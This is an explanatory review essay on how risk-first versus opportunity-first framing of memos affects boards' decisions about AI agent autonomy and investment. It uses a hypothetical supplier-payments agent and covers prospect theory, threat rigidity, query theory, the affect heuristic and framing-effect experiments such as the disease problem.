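# Risk-first and opportunity-first framings in organisational decisions about AI autonomy and investment

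## What it means to start from risk or from opportunity

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what a system may do without a person's approval and how much money to put into it. The people who prepare such a decision can present it starting from what could go wrong if the organisation acts (risk-first framing) or from what the organisation could gain (opportunity-first framing). They may present the gain as unconditional or as available only once someone has shown that the system is safe. When the presentation changes the choice, researchers call this a framing effect.

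Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, compared seven published definitions of "frame" and found that the word referred to two different things, the words a speaker uses and the listener's own understanding of the situation. A memo to a board is a frame in the first sense. We need evidence to tell whether it changes what the board members think the decision is about, and then what they choose.

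A firm might use an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, to prepare payments to suppliers, with a clerk approving each payment before it is sent. With this sign-off, the agent is certain to save the firm $1.0m a year compared with the old manual process. Without it, there is a 90% chance that the agent saves $1.5m and a 10% chance that wrong or fraudulent payments leave the firm $2.0m worse off than under the manual process. The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Keeping sign-off has an expected value of $1.0m, and removing it has an expected value of 0.9 × $1.5m − 0.1 × $2.0m = $1.15m.

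The figures are hypothetical, but finance departments now face decisions of this kind. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) cites a report in which 67% of finance teams already use AI in accounts payable, the function that pays suppliers. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a trial by the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust in which agents start and complete payments of approved invoices.

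The finance director could write a risk-first memo:

> Removing sign-off exposes us to a 10% chance of losing $2.0m; otherwise it saves $1.5m a year. Keeping sign-off saves $1.0m for certain.

Or an opportunity-first one:

> Removing sign-off gives us a 90% chance of saving $1.5m a year, compared with the certain $1.0m we save by keeping it. It also gives us a 10% chance of losing $2.0m.

Both memos contain every figure. Whichever memo it reads, a board that ranks options by expected value removes sign-off, and a board that cannot afford to lose $2.0m keeps it. Neither board is obviously wrong, and neither shows a framing effect, which would require the same board to keep sign-off after one memo and remove it after the other.

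### What a framing can change

"Risk" and "opportunity" each cover several things, and a memo can alter one of them while it leaves the rest alone.

Gain-loss framing changes the reference point, the level against which the reader judges an outcome to be a gain or a loss. The director can judge the payments decision against the manual process, what the firm saves today, or a budget that already assumes the larger saving.

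| Outcomes counted from | Keep sign-off | Remove sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| The old manual process | +$1.0m for certain | 90%: +$1.5m; 10%: −$2.0m |
| Today's saving of $1.0m | No change | 90%: +$0.5m; 10%: −$3.0m |
| A budget that assumes $1.5m | −$0.5m for certain | 90%: on budget; 10%: −$3.5m |

The firm ends up with the same money in every row, and removing sign-off is always $0.15m better on average. But a manager who measures results against today's saving can avoid any loss by keeping sign-off, while one who measures them against the budget can meet it only by removing sign-off. Prospect theory, which says people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, predicts that the second manager will be more willing to gamble, so a memo that emphasises losses can push a board towards autonomy.

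Framing a decision as a threat or an opportunity involves control as well as gains and losses. The management researchers Dutton and Jackson, quoted in George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, define a threat as a bad situation that will probably bring a loss and that leaves the people in it "relatively little control". They define an opportunity as a positive situation with a likely gain and a fair amount of control. George and colleagues argue that managers who expect to lose resources look for unfamiliar and riskier solutions, while those who expect to lose control go back to established routines. Earlier studies reviewed in the same article found correlations of only .50 to .56 between the resource and control dimensions of managers' perceptions, so a manager can see one kind of threat without the other.

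In the payments case, "our processing costs are well above our competitors'" describes a threat to resources and favours removing sign-off, while "we would not know what the agent had paid until the end of the month" describes a threat to control and favours keeping it. The effects of opportunities may not simply be the reverse of the effects of threats. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, which measured resources and control separately, found the effects that earlier work predicted for threats but not those it predicted for opportunities.

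A writer can also change what the reader sees first without changing the content. Druckman recounts an old American survey on whether to admit reporters from Communist countries. When the question was asked on its own, 36% of respondents agreed, but 73% agreed when it followed a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The earlier question had brought a norm of even-handedness to mind. A board paper that puts ten pages on fraud before one page on savings could have a similar effect, although a payments decision has consequences that a survey answer doesn't.

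The burden of proof determines who must show what before a project can go ahead. Suppose the agent has only a short record, and nobody can say whether the chance of the $2.0m loss is 5% or 20%. Removing sign-off is worth about $1.33m on average at 5%, but only $0.80m at 20%, which is less than keeping it. The two options break even when the chance of loss is one in seven. Since neither side can show whether the risk is above or below that level, sign-off stays if the agent's supporters bear the burden of proof and is removed if its critics do. The framing thus affects the decision by setting the default, even if no board member has any psychological bias. Laws and company policies on proof fix such defaults in advance.

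Finally, a memo that starts from risk has to name one, and not acting can be risky too. The director could write, "If our competitors remove sign-off and we keep it, they will have $0.5m a year more than we do to spend on lower prices." This sentence describes a danger but argues for more autonomy. *Risky choice framing by experience* (Kühberger, 2021) lists a related category from psychology, goal framing, alongside the framing of risky choices and of single attributes. A typical goal-framing message promotes an action by stressing either the benefit of taking it or the harm of not taking it. In an experiment by Meyerowitz and Chaiken that Druckman describes, women who read that skipping a breast self-examination lowers the chance of finding a treatable tumour were more likely to do one than women who read that doing it raises the chance.

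A framing described as "risk-first" can therefore support spending more. Fear of falling behind supports a larger AI budget. Fear of the $2.0m loss may also support one, if the firm responds by buying fraud detection and paying people to test the agent. Only the second fear is risk-first in the strict sense, which concerns what could go wrong if the organisation acts. Businesses often call both fears "risk", so a survey or experiment that reports an effect of "risk framing" is hard to interpret without knowing which danger its participants read about.

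### Plain and conditional opportunity

The opportunity-first memo above is the plain kind, which leads with the gain and calls for a decision now. A conditional memo might read: "Once the agent has handled six months of payments under sign-off with errors below an agreed limit, we can remove sign-off and aim for $1.5m a year." The potential gain is the same, but the conditional memo keeps sign-off for now and puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove it. Its immediate effect is therefore closer to that of the risk-first memo. Unlike the risk-first memo, it specifies the conditions for removing sign-off.

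The conditional memo also adds a third option to the plain memo's choice between keeping and removing, which is to test first and then decide. If a board rejects the plain proposal but accepts the conditional one, the wording may have had no effect, and the board may just want to know more before it commits. Researchers who compare the two kinds of memo need to keep the options the same in both before they can attribute a difference in decisions to framing.

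The condition "once safety is shown" could be met next week or never, depending on who judges it and by what test. In the payments case, six months without a disaster would be weak evidence, because if the yearly chance of the large loss is 10%, spread evenly over the year, the agent gets through six months without it about 95% of the time. A useful condition would have to measure something more frequent, such as small errors or the agent's response to fake invoices planted by the firm's own auditors.

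### Rewording facts and selecting facts

Under the invariance principle, a framing effect is a mistake when the frames describe the same facts but lead to different choices. Tversky and Kahneman state the principle in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". It does not specify how much risk a firm should accept.

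In their medical example, respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 patients survive surgery and the period just after it, and that all 100 survive radiation treatment. Others read that 10 die during surgery or just after it, and that none die during radiation treatment. Both groups also read equivalent figures for one and five years, given as survival for the first group and deaths for the second. In the survival version, 18% of respondents chose radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version, and the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. Tversky and Kahneman note that decision-makers could protect against this effect by translating every description into one standard form or by ranking options by expected value. People do neither spontaneously. A finance department can do both on one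 page, as in the table of reference points for the payments decision.

Most framing outside the laboratory draws attention to particular aspects of an issue. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes this from framing that puts the same information in logically equivalent ways, such as "two-thirds win" and "one-third lose". In a review of experiments on political communication, Brugman and a co-author found that about nine in ten frames selected different aspects of an issue, while one in ten used logically equivalent wording.

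For the payments agent, "98% of payments are correct" and "2% of payments are wrong" state the same fact in different words, while a memo about a fraud at another company and a memo about the clerks' wasted hours present different facts. A board that reads only about the fraud and keeps sign-off has responded to relevant information. It may decide badly because the memo left something out or nobody asked, but its preferences do not contradict each other. Even when a board already knows all the facts, a change of emphasis can remind it of a consideration that deserves weight. So only a response to rewording clearly breaks the invariance principle. The director's two memos fall somewhere between the two types, since they contain the same figures in a different order. Druckman treats changes in question order as closer to emphasis than to equivalence.

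A board that decides differently when a memo is reworded is not always making an error. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, observe that a reader learns from both a sentence's content and the writer's choice of it over an equivalent one. Suppose a director who trusts the agent writes the opportunity-first memo 80% of the time, a director with doubts writes it 30% of the time, and the board initially thinks trust and doubt equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the opportunity-first memo raises the probability that the director trusts the agent from 50% to 73% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3)), and the risk-first memo lowers it to 22%. If the director knows the agent well, the board has a reason to treat the two memos differently. Sher and McKenzie therefore apply invariance only to descriptions that carry the same information, including any conveyed by the choice of words. They find strong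 evidence that word choice conveys information when a frame describes a single attribute, but consider its role in choices between a sure option and a gamble less clear.

In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) goes further and argues that many apparent framing effects may not be irrational. In one example, a basketball player is said to have "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. A reader who takes each figure to mean "at least" will reasonably rate the player higher in the first version. Tversky and Kahneman reply to such objections by asking whether people would, on reflection, regard the two versions as the same problem. Fisher answers that people who see both versions together face a different task and may read the numbers differently.

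These arguments are a weaker defence of being swayed by framing in a firm than in a psychology experiment. If company policy requires every proposal to open with its risks, the board can't infer from the opening what the director thinks of this agent. The arguments therefore don't justify a board becoming more cautious merely because of the template when it has all the figures.

### Autonomy, investment and restraint

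Autonomy is the range of actions an AI system may take without a person's approval. It comes in degrees. The firm could, for example, drop sign-off only for payments under $5,000 to known suppliers. The agents in the BILL pilot complete payments of approved invoices, so they have autonomy over carrying out a payment but not over deciding whether the firm should pay. PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop* (2026) reports a software vendor's forecast of a similar division, with routine payments automated and people still involved. Investment is the money an organisation commits to an AI system, including the cost of supervising it. Restraint means giving the system less autonomy or money than the organisation could, or giving it later.

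An organisation can be cautious about autonomy and bold about investment, or the reverse. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that companies are adopting AI agents faster while limiting what the agents may do. It cites a survey of 500 large firms by the technology company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research, in which almost 60% said their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys sells technology services to such firms and has an interest in how they see the problem, but the combination is familiar. The payments firm could buy the agent for all its subsidiaries and still have a clerk approve each transfer. A smaller competitor could spend a few thousand dollars on an off-the-shelf agent and let it pay suppliers unsupervised.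 The competitor would seem more cautious if judged only by its budget. Limiting autonomy can also raise the budget, because the clerks' time, the audit records and the test invoices cost money.

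## Theories of how framing changes a choice

Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) gives a way to calculate when changing the reference point will change the board's decision about the payments agent. Rival theories explain framing by how people react to danger, pursue goals, recall reasons or consult their feelings, and they do not always predict the same choice.

### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, divide a decision into two phases. In the framing phase, people form a picture of the options and their possible outcomes. In the valuation phase, they value each option as they pictured it and choose the one with the highest value. The mathematics covers only valuation, and they wrote that "no formal theory" of framing was available. Prospect theory can therefore predict what a board will prefer if it measures gains and losses against the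 budget, but not whether a particular memo will make the board do so.

Valuation begins at the reference point, which has a value of zero, and takes no account of people's total wealth. The further an outcome lies from the reference point, the less an extra dollar matters: going from no loss to a $0.5m loss feels worse than going from $3.0m to $3.5m. This makes the value curve bend, so that people tend to be cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is loss aversion. The usual formula, with x as the gain or loss, is:

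> v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
>
> v(x) = −λ(−x)^0.88 for losses

An exponent of 1 would make the curve straight, and 0.88 bends it slightly. The parameter λ is the weight of a loss relative to a gain of the same size, so at λ = 1 they count equally.

The standard values, 0.88 for the exponent and 2.25 for λ, are medians from an experiment Tversky and Kahneman ran with 25 graduate students. Over three one-hour sessions, the students chose between gambles and sure amounts. They received a flat fee, so the gambles were hypothetical. The typical student would risk an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a win of at least $202.

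Another pair of problems in the experiment shows the effect of the reference point. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger prize. They needed the prize to be $62 larger to accept the extra $30 of possible loss. The experimenters then added $70 to the three fixed amounts, which turned every outcome into a gain. Now the students accepted $30 less in the worse outcome for only $29 more in the better one.

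The same formula gives a score for each option in the payments decision. The calculation below uses amounts in millions of dollars and the stated probabilities. It leaves out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that deals with how people distort probabilities. Counted from the old manual process with λ = 2.25, the options score as follows:

> Keep sign-off: 1.0^0.88 = 1.00
>
> Remove sign-off: 0.9 × 1.5^0.88 − 0.1 × 2.25 × 2.0^0.88 = 1.286 − 0.414 = 0.87

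The board keeps sign-off, although removing it has the higher expected value. Suppose instead that the board counts from the budget that assumes $1.5m, perhaps because it believes a competitor has already saved that much. Keeping sign-off is now a certain shortfall, and both scores are negative:

> Keep sign-off: −2.25 × 0.5^0.88 = −1.22
>
> Remove sign-off: 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 2.25 × 3.5^0.88 = −0.68

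The smaller negative score wins, so the board removes sign-off. Its preference has flipped without any change in the money.

The curve also affects how high a chance of the large loss each board will accept. A board that measures outcomes against the manual process would keep sign-off once that chance passed about 8%, well below the break-even point of about 14%. A board that measures them against the budget would remove sign-off at any chance up to about 18%. It would therefore sometimes take a gamble that loses the firm money on average, because the alternative is a certain shortfall.

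Both memos in the payments example describe outcomes relative to the manual process. If the board keeps that process as its reference point, prospect theory predicts that the two memos will lead to the same choice. Under this theory, a risk-first opening has an effect only if it changes what the board regards as normal.

### How strong is loss aversion?

When the manual process is the reference point, the option that scores higher depends on λ. At λ = 1.31, removing sign-off scores 1.04, which is higher than the score for keeping it. The table below covers three published values of λ, and each cell gives the score for keeping sign-off followed by the score for removing it.

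| Outcomes counted from | λ = 2.25 | λ = 1.955 | λ = 1.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old manual process | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.04 |
| Today's saving of $1.0m | 0 / −0.10 | 0 / −0.03 | 0 / 0.14 |
| A budget that assumes $1.5m | −1.22 / −0.68 | −1.06 / −0.59 | −0.71 / −0.39 |

λ does not affect the choice in the bottom row, because no outcome there is a gain and λ multiplies both scores equally. In the other rows, removing sign-off could bring a gain or a loss, so a high enough λ leads the board to keep sign-off. The board's choice changes at a λ of about 1.55 when it measures from the manual process and 1.86 when it measures from today's saving.

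*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) gives the middle value, a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. It uses 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) gives the lowest value.

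Much of the gap reflects which estimates each team included. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the larger study, describes how the teams' criteria differed. Brown's team accepted any empirical estimate of λ, including ones from share prices, television game shows and transport surveys. Walasek's team used only published experiments on gambles that mixed gains and losses, and only where they could obtain the raw data. They recalculated the resulting 19 estimates, from 17 articles, using a single version of prospect theory. The broad approach covers more settings but keeps any flaws in the original methods, while the narrow one makes the estimates comparable but leaves a small sample.

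Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, show how a common method of measuring loss aversion could overstate it. The method estimates λ from a list of gambles in which the prize stays fixed and the possible loss grows. One such list offered an even chance of winning $100 against losses of $10, $25, $50 or $100. Most of the losses are smaller than the prize, so a participant who turns down gambles by mistake or at random looks loss-averse. Random answers to this list would produce an average λ of 3.47.

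When the pair reran a list of small lotteries in its original order, the mean λ was 1.59. Shuffling the losses lowered it to 1.32. They then ran five studies with 2,001 participants in total, spreading the losses evenly above and below the gains and presenting them in random order. Loss aversion disappeared for small sums, was weak at losses averaging $40 (mean λ 1.16), and was clearer at $100 (mean λ 1.54). The value at $100 is almost exactly the λ at which the choice in the payments decision changes.

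The case for loss aversion does not depend on one kind of list, however. Brown and colleagues found that few features of a study's design were strongly related to the size of its estimate. In their raw data, 93.9% of the estimates were above 1. The median was only 1.69, lower than the mean, which a few very high values pull up. There is good evidence that people usually give losses extra weight when the stakes are substantial, but weaker evidence that they give them twice the weight, and 2.25 is too high as a default.

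None of these averages measures the λ of a company board. A $2.0m loss is far larger than any in Zeif and Yechiam's experiments, which would suggest a high λ if loss aversion keeps growing with the stakes. But the money belongs to the firm, and $2.0m may be a small sum for a large firm. λ may also not be a fixed trait of the person deciding. In *Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts*, Kellen, Klauer and colleagues cite reports that loss aversion can vanish or reverse depending on the context of the choice.

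### The rest of the curve, and the missing probabilities

The exponent is uncertain too. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of prospect theory's other parameters from 166 papers. The averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so the curve bends more than the standard 0.88 implies. With these exponents, when outcomes are counted from the manual process, keeping sign-off scores higher even at λ = 1.31, by 1.00 to 0.97. When they are counted from today's saving, removing sign-off scores higher even at λ = 2.25, because a sharper bend makes the first $0.5m of extra savings more attractive relative to a $3.0m loss.

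These mixtures of parameters are only illustrations, because researchers estimate the parameters jointly and the values tend to be correlated. Imai and colleagues also found that the method of measurement was the best single predictor of the results, and that much of the variation between studies remained unexplained. Putting one set of values into the formula cannot give a precise prediction of a board's decision.

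The calculation so far has used the stated probabilities. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. With their median estimates, a 10% chance of a loss counts as if it were about 17%, and a 90% chance of a gain as if it were about 71%. Both distortions count against the agent. With the manual process as the reference point and λ = 2.25, the score for removing sign-off falls from 0.87 to 0.31, and keeping sign-off wins even if λ is only 1. With the budget as the reference point, removing sign-off still wins narrowly, scoring −1.15 against −1.22 for keeping it. Changing the reference point therefore still reverses the choice, and the dispute over λ no longer determines whether it does.

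Certainty makes a saving more attractive. At a workshop, the same researchers gave 156 money managers hypothetical bets on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones share index. In one choice, 68% preferred a guaranteed $25,000 to a bet that would usually pay at least as much but might pay nothing. The researchers then removed $25,000 from both options in one range of outcomes, so that neither guaranteed a payment. This time, 77% chose the riskier option, which could pay $75,000. Keeping sign-off has the same attraction as the guaranteed payment, and a memo that calls the $1.0m saving "certain" draws attention to that certainty.

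Under probability weighting, people gamble to escape a probable loss but pay to insure against an improbable one, so the common summary that people gamble when they face losses is incomplete. In the experiment with the 25 students, 87% of choices were risk-seeking when the loss had a probability of at least one half, but 80% were risk-averse when its probability was one in ten or less. With the weights included, the board that counts from the budget would refuse to remove sign-off once the chance of the large loss passed about 11%, rather than the 18% calculated earlier. The board that counts from the manual process would refuse at about 2%.

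If the danger of an AI system is a rare and large failure, prospect theory predicts a weaker preference for autonomy than people usually assume. In every version of the calculation, though, the board that measures outcomes against the budget accepts more danger than the one that measures them against the manual process.

### Threat rigidity

After reviewing earlier studies of stressed individuals, groups under pressure and organisations in crisis, the management researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a theory in 1981 of how people respond to threats. It does not use reference points. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, they argued that when vital interests are threatened, people pay attention to less information and control passes to fewer, more senior people. Both effects push people towards the response they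 know best.

In the payments firm, a memo about fraud might lead the board to study past losses and overlook the clerks' hours. The board might take the decision away from the finance department and then settle on the procedure everyone understands, having a clerk approve each payment. It could do all this without comparing the value of $1.5m with that of $2.0m.

The theory predicts a retreat to routine, which usually means restraint when the AI system is new. But if a firm's agents had paid suppliers unsupervised for three years, unsupervised payment would be the routine. Habit would then favour leaving the agents alone, while the tendency to centralise control would favour bringing back approvals, so the theory makes no clear prediction for that firm.

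Staw, Sandelands and Dutton predict that a group will unite behind its leaders and ignore dissent if it blames a threat on an outside enemy and expects to win. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, they predict that cohesion will fall, dissent will appear and control will loosen. A memo about criminal gangs that forge invoices could therefore unite the board around sign-off. If the memo instead traced the same losses to the firm's own weak controls, the board could start to argue about whether sign-off works.

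Rigidity is not always a mistake. According to Psych Safety's summary, the 1981 paper held that a familiar response may be right when conditions change gradually, but is dangerous when they change so much that past experience no longer applies. A clerk who has caught forged invoices for ten years may also catch an agent's errors, but that experience is of little help if the agent makes ten thousand payments an hour.

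Much of the theory's original evidence about individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s, and those studies did not all define threat or control in the same way. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of later work and found that researchers had often failed to keep to the theory's assumptions and core arguments. It calls for clearer accounts of which threats produce rigidity. A study in which threatened managers become cautious is consistent with the theory, but it tests the proposed mechanism only if it also measures what information they used and who made the decision.

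George and colleagues reconcile this theory with prospect theory by separating the loss of resources from the loss of control, as in the payments example. They also cite the management scholar William Ocasio's argument that prospect theory applies when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are specified, while threat rigidity applies when nobody knows the probabilities. A board that trusts the 10% figure is in the first situation, but one whose advisers can't say whether the figure is 5% or 20% is closer to the second. Most organisations with a new AI system and a short record of its errors are also closer to the second.

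Managers hold both views. George and colleagues describe interviews by James March and Zur Shapira in which managers thought risk-taking easier to justify when a firm was missing its targets, as prospect theory would predict, but also when ample assets made them confident they were still in control. When managers can't tell which kind of threat they face, George and colleagues expect them to respond to both, with one substantive action and one largely symbolic one. For example, a payments firm might remove sign-off for routine invoices and announce an oversight committee that seldom meets.

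### Regulatory focus

The psychologist E. Tory Higgins developed regulatory focus theory in the 1990s to distinguish two ways of pursuing a goal. In a promotion focus, people think about advancement and want to avoid missing a chance. In a prevention focus, they think about safety and duty and want to avoid doing harm. Some people lean towards one focus by temperament, but a task or a message can also prompt either one.

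The distinction between promotion and prevention focus differs from the one between gains and losses. "We will miss $0.5m of savings" is bad news about advancement, and "every payment will stay secure" is good news about safety. A memo can therefore create a prevention focus in a cheerful tone. The two focuses differ in which kind of error the reader wants to avoid. The board errs by acting if it removes sign-off and the agent pays a fraudster, and by not acting if it keeps sign-off when the agent would have been reliable. A promotion focus makes the second error more troubling than the first, and a prevention focus does the reverse.

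A risk-first memo should encourage a prevention focus and so favour sign-off. But a prevention focus can also lead directors to gamble if the firm has fallen below a level they feel obliged to maintain, such as a minimum cash reserve, and only a gamble can restore it.

The theory also suggests that a message is more persuasive when it matches the reader's existing focus, so a risk committee and a product team might respond differently to the same memo. An organisation that tested its wording only on the product team would learn little about how the committee would respond.

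### Query theory

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory in 2007 to explain why owners usually ask more for an object than buyers will pay for it. Economists had long attributed this gap, known as the endowment effect, to loss aversion, because selling an object means losing it. But Zeif and Yechiam found the endowment effect among people who showed no loss aversion over money, and found only a weak correlation between the two. These findings leave room for an explanation that doesn't depend on loss aversion, such as query theory.

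According to query theory, people decide what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions and answering them from memory. An owner first asks why they should keep the object, and a buyer first asks why they should keep the money. Recalling answers to the first question makes answers to the next one harder to recall, so people end up with more reasons for the side they consider first, and the balance of reasons decides their choice.

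In the payments decision, a risk-first memo leads board members to ask first why they should not trust the agent. They think of forged invoices, an angry supplier and last year's software failure. When they turn to the benefits, fewer come to mind than if they had started there. The opportunity-first memo reverses the order and should produce a longer list of benefits and a shorter list of dangers. This can happen without any change in the probabilities or the value of money.

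However, because a clerk already approves each payment, board members may start by asking why they should change anything, whatever the memo puts first. The memo's wording would then have to overcome their tendency to start with that question.

Under this theory the effect depends on memory, so the order should matter less when a board has a full written list of benefits and dangers, because its members have less to recall. The order should matter most in a discussion without papers, where the first speaker sets the question that everyone else tries to answer.

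### The affect heuristic

Paul Slovic, Melissa Finucane and other psychologists use "affect" for the quick sense that something is good or bad. In the affect heuristic, people use that feeling to judge an option's risks and benefits. If they like a technology, they tend to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and if they dislike it they do the opposite. Risky activities often survive because they bring large benefits, so actual risk and benefit often rise together, but people's judgements of them tend to move in opposite directions.

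Through the affect heuristic, information about an option's benefits can change beliefs about its risks, and vice versa. A board that reads an enthusiastic account of the agent's savings may conclude that fraud is unlikely, even though the account does not mention fraud. A frightening story about a forged invoice may make the same board doubt the $1.5m saving. Prospect theory, by contrast, takes the possible outcomes and their stated chances as given and describes how people weigh them.

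The effect can be largest when the estimates are vague. If the chance of the large loss could be anything from 5% to 20%, a board that likes the agent can settle on 5% and remove sign-off, while a board that dislikes it can settle on 20% and keep sign-off. Each could then defend its decision by expected value. An outsider who saw only the calculations would find no framing effect, because the framing had already influenced which probability each board chose.

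In this theory, the order of the memo matters only through how it leaves the reader feeling. A vivid story on the last page could outweigh several dry pages of risks at the beginning, whereas in query theory the opening has more influence.

### Where the predictions conflict

All these theories can explain a board that reads the risk-first memo and keeps sign-off, so that result alone cannot show which of them is right. They separate when the memo still opens with the danger of acting but measures everything against the budget:

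> Removing sign-off exposes us to a 10% chance of ending the year $3.5m below budget; otherwise we meet it. Keeping sign-off leaves us $0.5m below budget for certain.

Under prospect theory, the certain shortfall makes the gamble more acceptable. Under threat rigidity, a worse threat gives the board more reason to keep the procedure it knows. The table is based on the assumptions that sign-off is the established routine and that the board sees the danger as a threat to its control. The prospect theory entries omit probability weighting.

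| Theory | What the risk-first memo can change | If the memo counts from the manual process | If the memo counts from the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | The reference point | Keep sign-off if λ is above about 1.55 | **Remove sign-off** |
| Threat rigidity | Attention to information, and who decides | Keep sign-off | **Keep sign-off** |
| Regulatory focus | Which error the board most wants to avoid | Keep sign-off | Unclear: sign-off prevents the large loss, but only removing it can meet the budget |
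| Query theory | Which reasons come to mind | Lean towards sign-off | Lean towards sign-off, unless the shortfall prompts the board to ask first why it should change |
| Affect heuristic | Beliefs about the agent's risks and benefits | Lean towards sign-off | Depends on whether the board feels worse about the agent or about the shortfall |

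## Experiments that describe the same outcomes as gains or losses

The best-known test of whether wording alone can change a choice concerns public health. Tversky and Kahneman published it in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), and hundreds of later papers have reported similar framing effects.

### The disease problem

Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. They chose between a programme with a certain result and one whose result depended on chance. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

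| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Share choosing the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600; 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies; 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The gamble saves 200 people on average, as many as the sure programme, and 400 deaths out of 600 is the same as 200 lives saved. Both groups therefore faced the same choice, yet the share taking the sure programme differed by 50 percentage points. According to prospect theory, this happened because the first wording makes readers count from 600 deaths, so every outcome is a gain, while the second makes them count from no deaths, so every outcome is a loss.

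The loss wording in the disease problem made people more willing to gamble, although some experiments with business scenarios have found the reverse. That wording describes both options as losses. To imitate it, the finance director would have to write that sign-off "gives up $0.5m of a possible $1.5m" and also describe removing sign-off as a possible shortfall. A typical risk-first memo describes the danger of only one option, so the other looks harmless, and the disease problem does not test the effect of such a memo.

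### How large the effect is

Researchers compare experiments using a measure called d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. When people choose between two options, d is roughly 0.3 if 42% of one group and 58% of the other take the gamble, and about 0.6 if the shares are 36% and 64%.

In 1998 Kühberger combined 230 effect sizes from 136 papers, with about 30,000 participants, and found an average framing effect of about d = 0.31. Some of the experiments closely followed the disease problem, while others changed the subject, the way they introduced risk or the number of choices each person made. In 2018 he and a colleague repeated the analysis, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. The estimate rose to 0.52, and the averages for different designs ranged from 0.16 to 0.91. In a 1999 analysis of only those problems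 built like the disease problem, 63% of participants chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss.

Large coordinated studies give a firmer estimate because they include every result, significant or not. In the 2014 Many Labs project, 36 research teams ran the disease problem and found a d of 0.60. *To save or lose?* (Im and Chen, 2022) analysed a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic in which 102,830 people in 49 countries answered a version of the problem. It found the effect in every country, with an average of 0.61 on a scale similar to d. The original result was about 1.05 on that scale, so the effect is real but only slightly more than half as large as the first experiment suggested.

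*Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (2022), by the psychologist Michael DeKay and co-authors, tested whether the result depends on details of this problem, such as the number 600 or the fact that lives are at stake. It divided participants among many tiny studies, each with a different combination of features. The first of its three metastudies varied whether the problem concerned people, money, animals or crops, how much was at stake, how likely the gamble was to succeed, and which option came first. Across all three, with 2,338 participants in total, the effect generalised well over most of the features. It averaged about 26 percentage points in the first metastudy.

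Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports an exception. In the autumn of 2020, he asked 1,000 respondents to an American survey to imagine they were in charge of their state's pandemic policy. In this scenario, ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and respondents chose between two slower ways of reopening, with the same numbers as in the disease problem. The share choosing the sure option was only about 5 percentage points higher in the lives-saved version, a difference that could be due to chance.

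One possible reason is that people think harder about a choice when it resembles one they are living through. Some details of the survey count against this. The gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 and 6 points among those who did not, though the first group had only 134 members and its gap was not statistically significant. Gaines also repeated the figure of 600 in the lives-saved version, which made it easier to see that the two options were equal on average. Most of the 11 other pandemic estimates he collected were at least as large as the Many Labs result. His study shows that a fairly modest rewrite can remove most of the effect, though it does not put the general effect in doubt. A memo about a payments agent differs from the original much more than his survey question did.

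### Do readers take "200" to mean "at least 200"?

The psychologist David Mandel objected that the two wordings may not mean the same thing to readers. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", the sure programme might save more. If they take "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400", it might save fewer than 200. Someone who picked the sure programme only in the first version would then be responding sensibly to different information, as in Fisher's basketball example.

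Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the sure programme in the lives-saved version and 26% in the deaths version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 percentage points to 16. But each group had only about 38 people, and a reduction of that size could easily have been due to chance.

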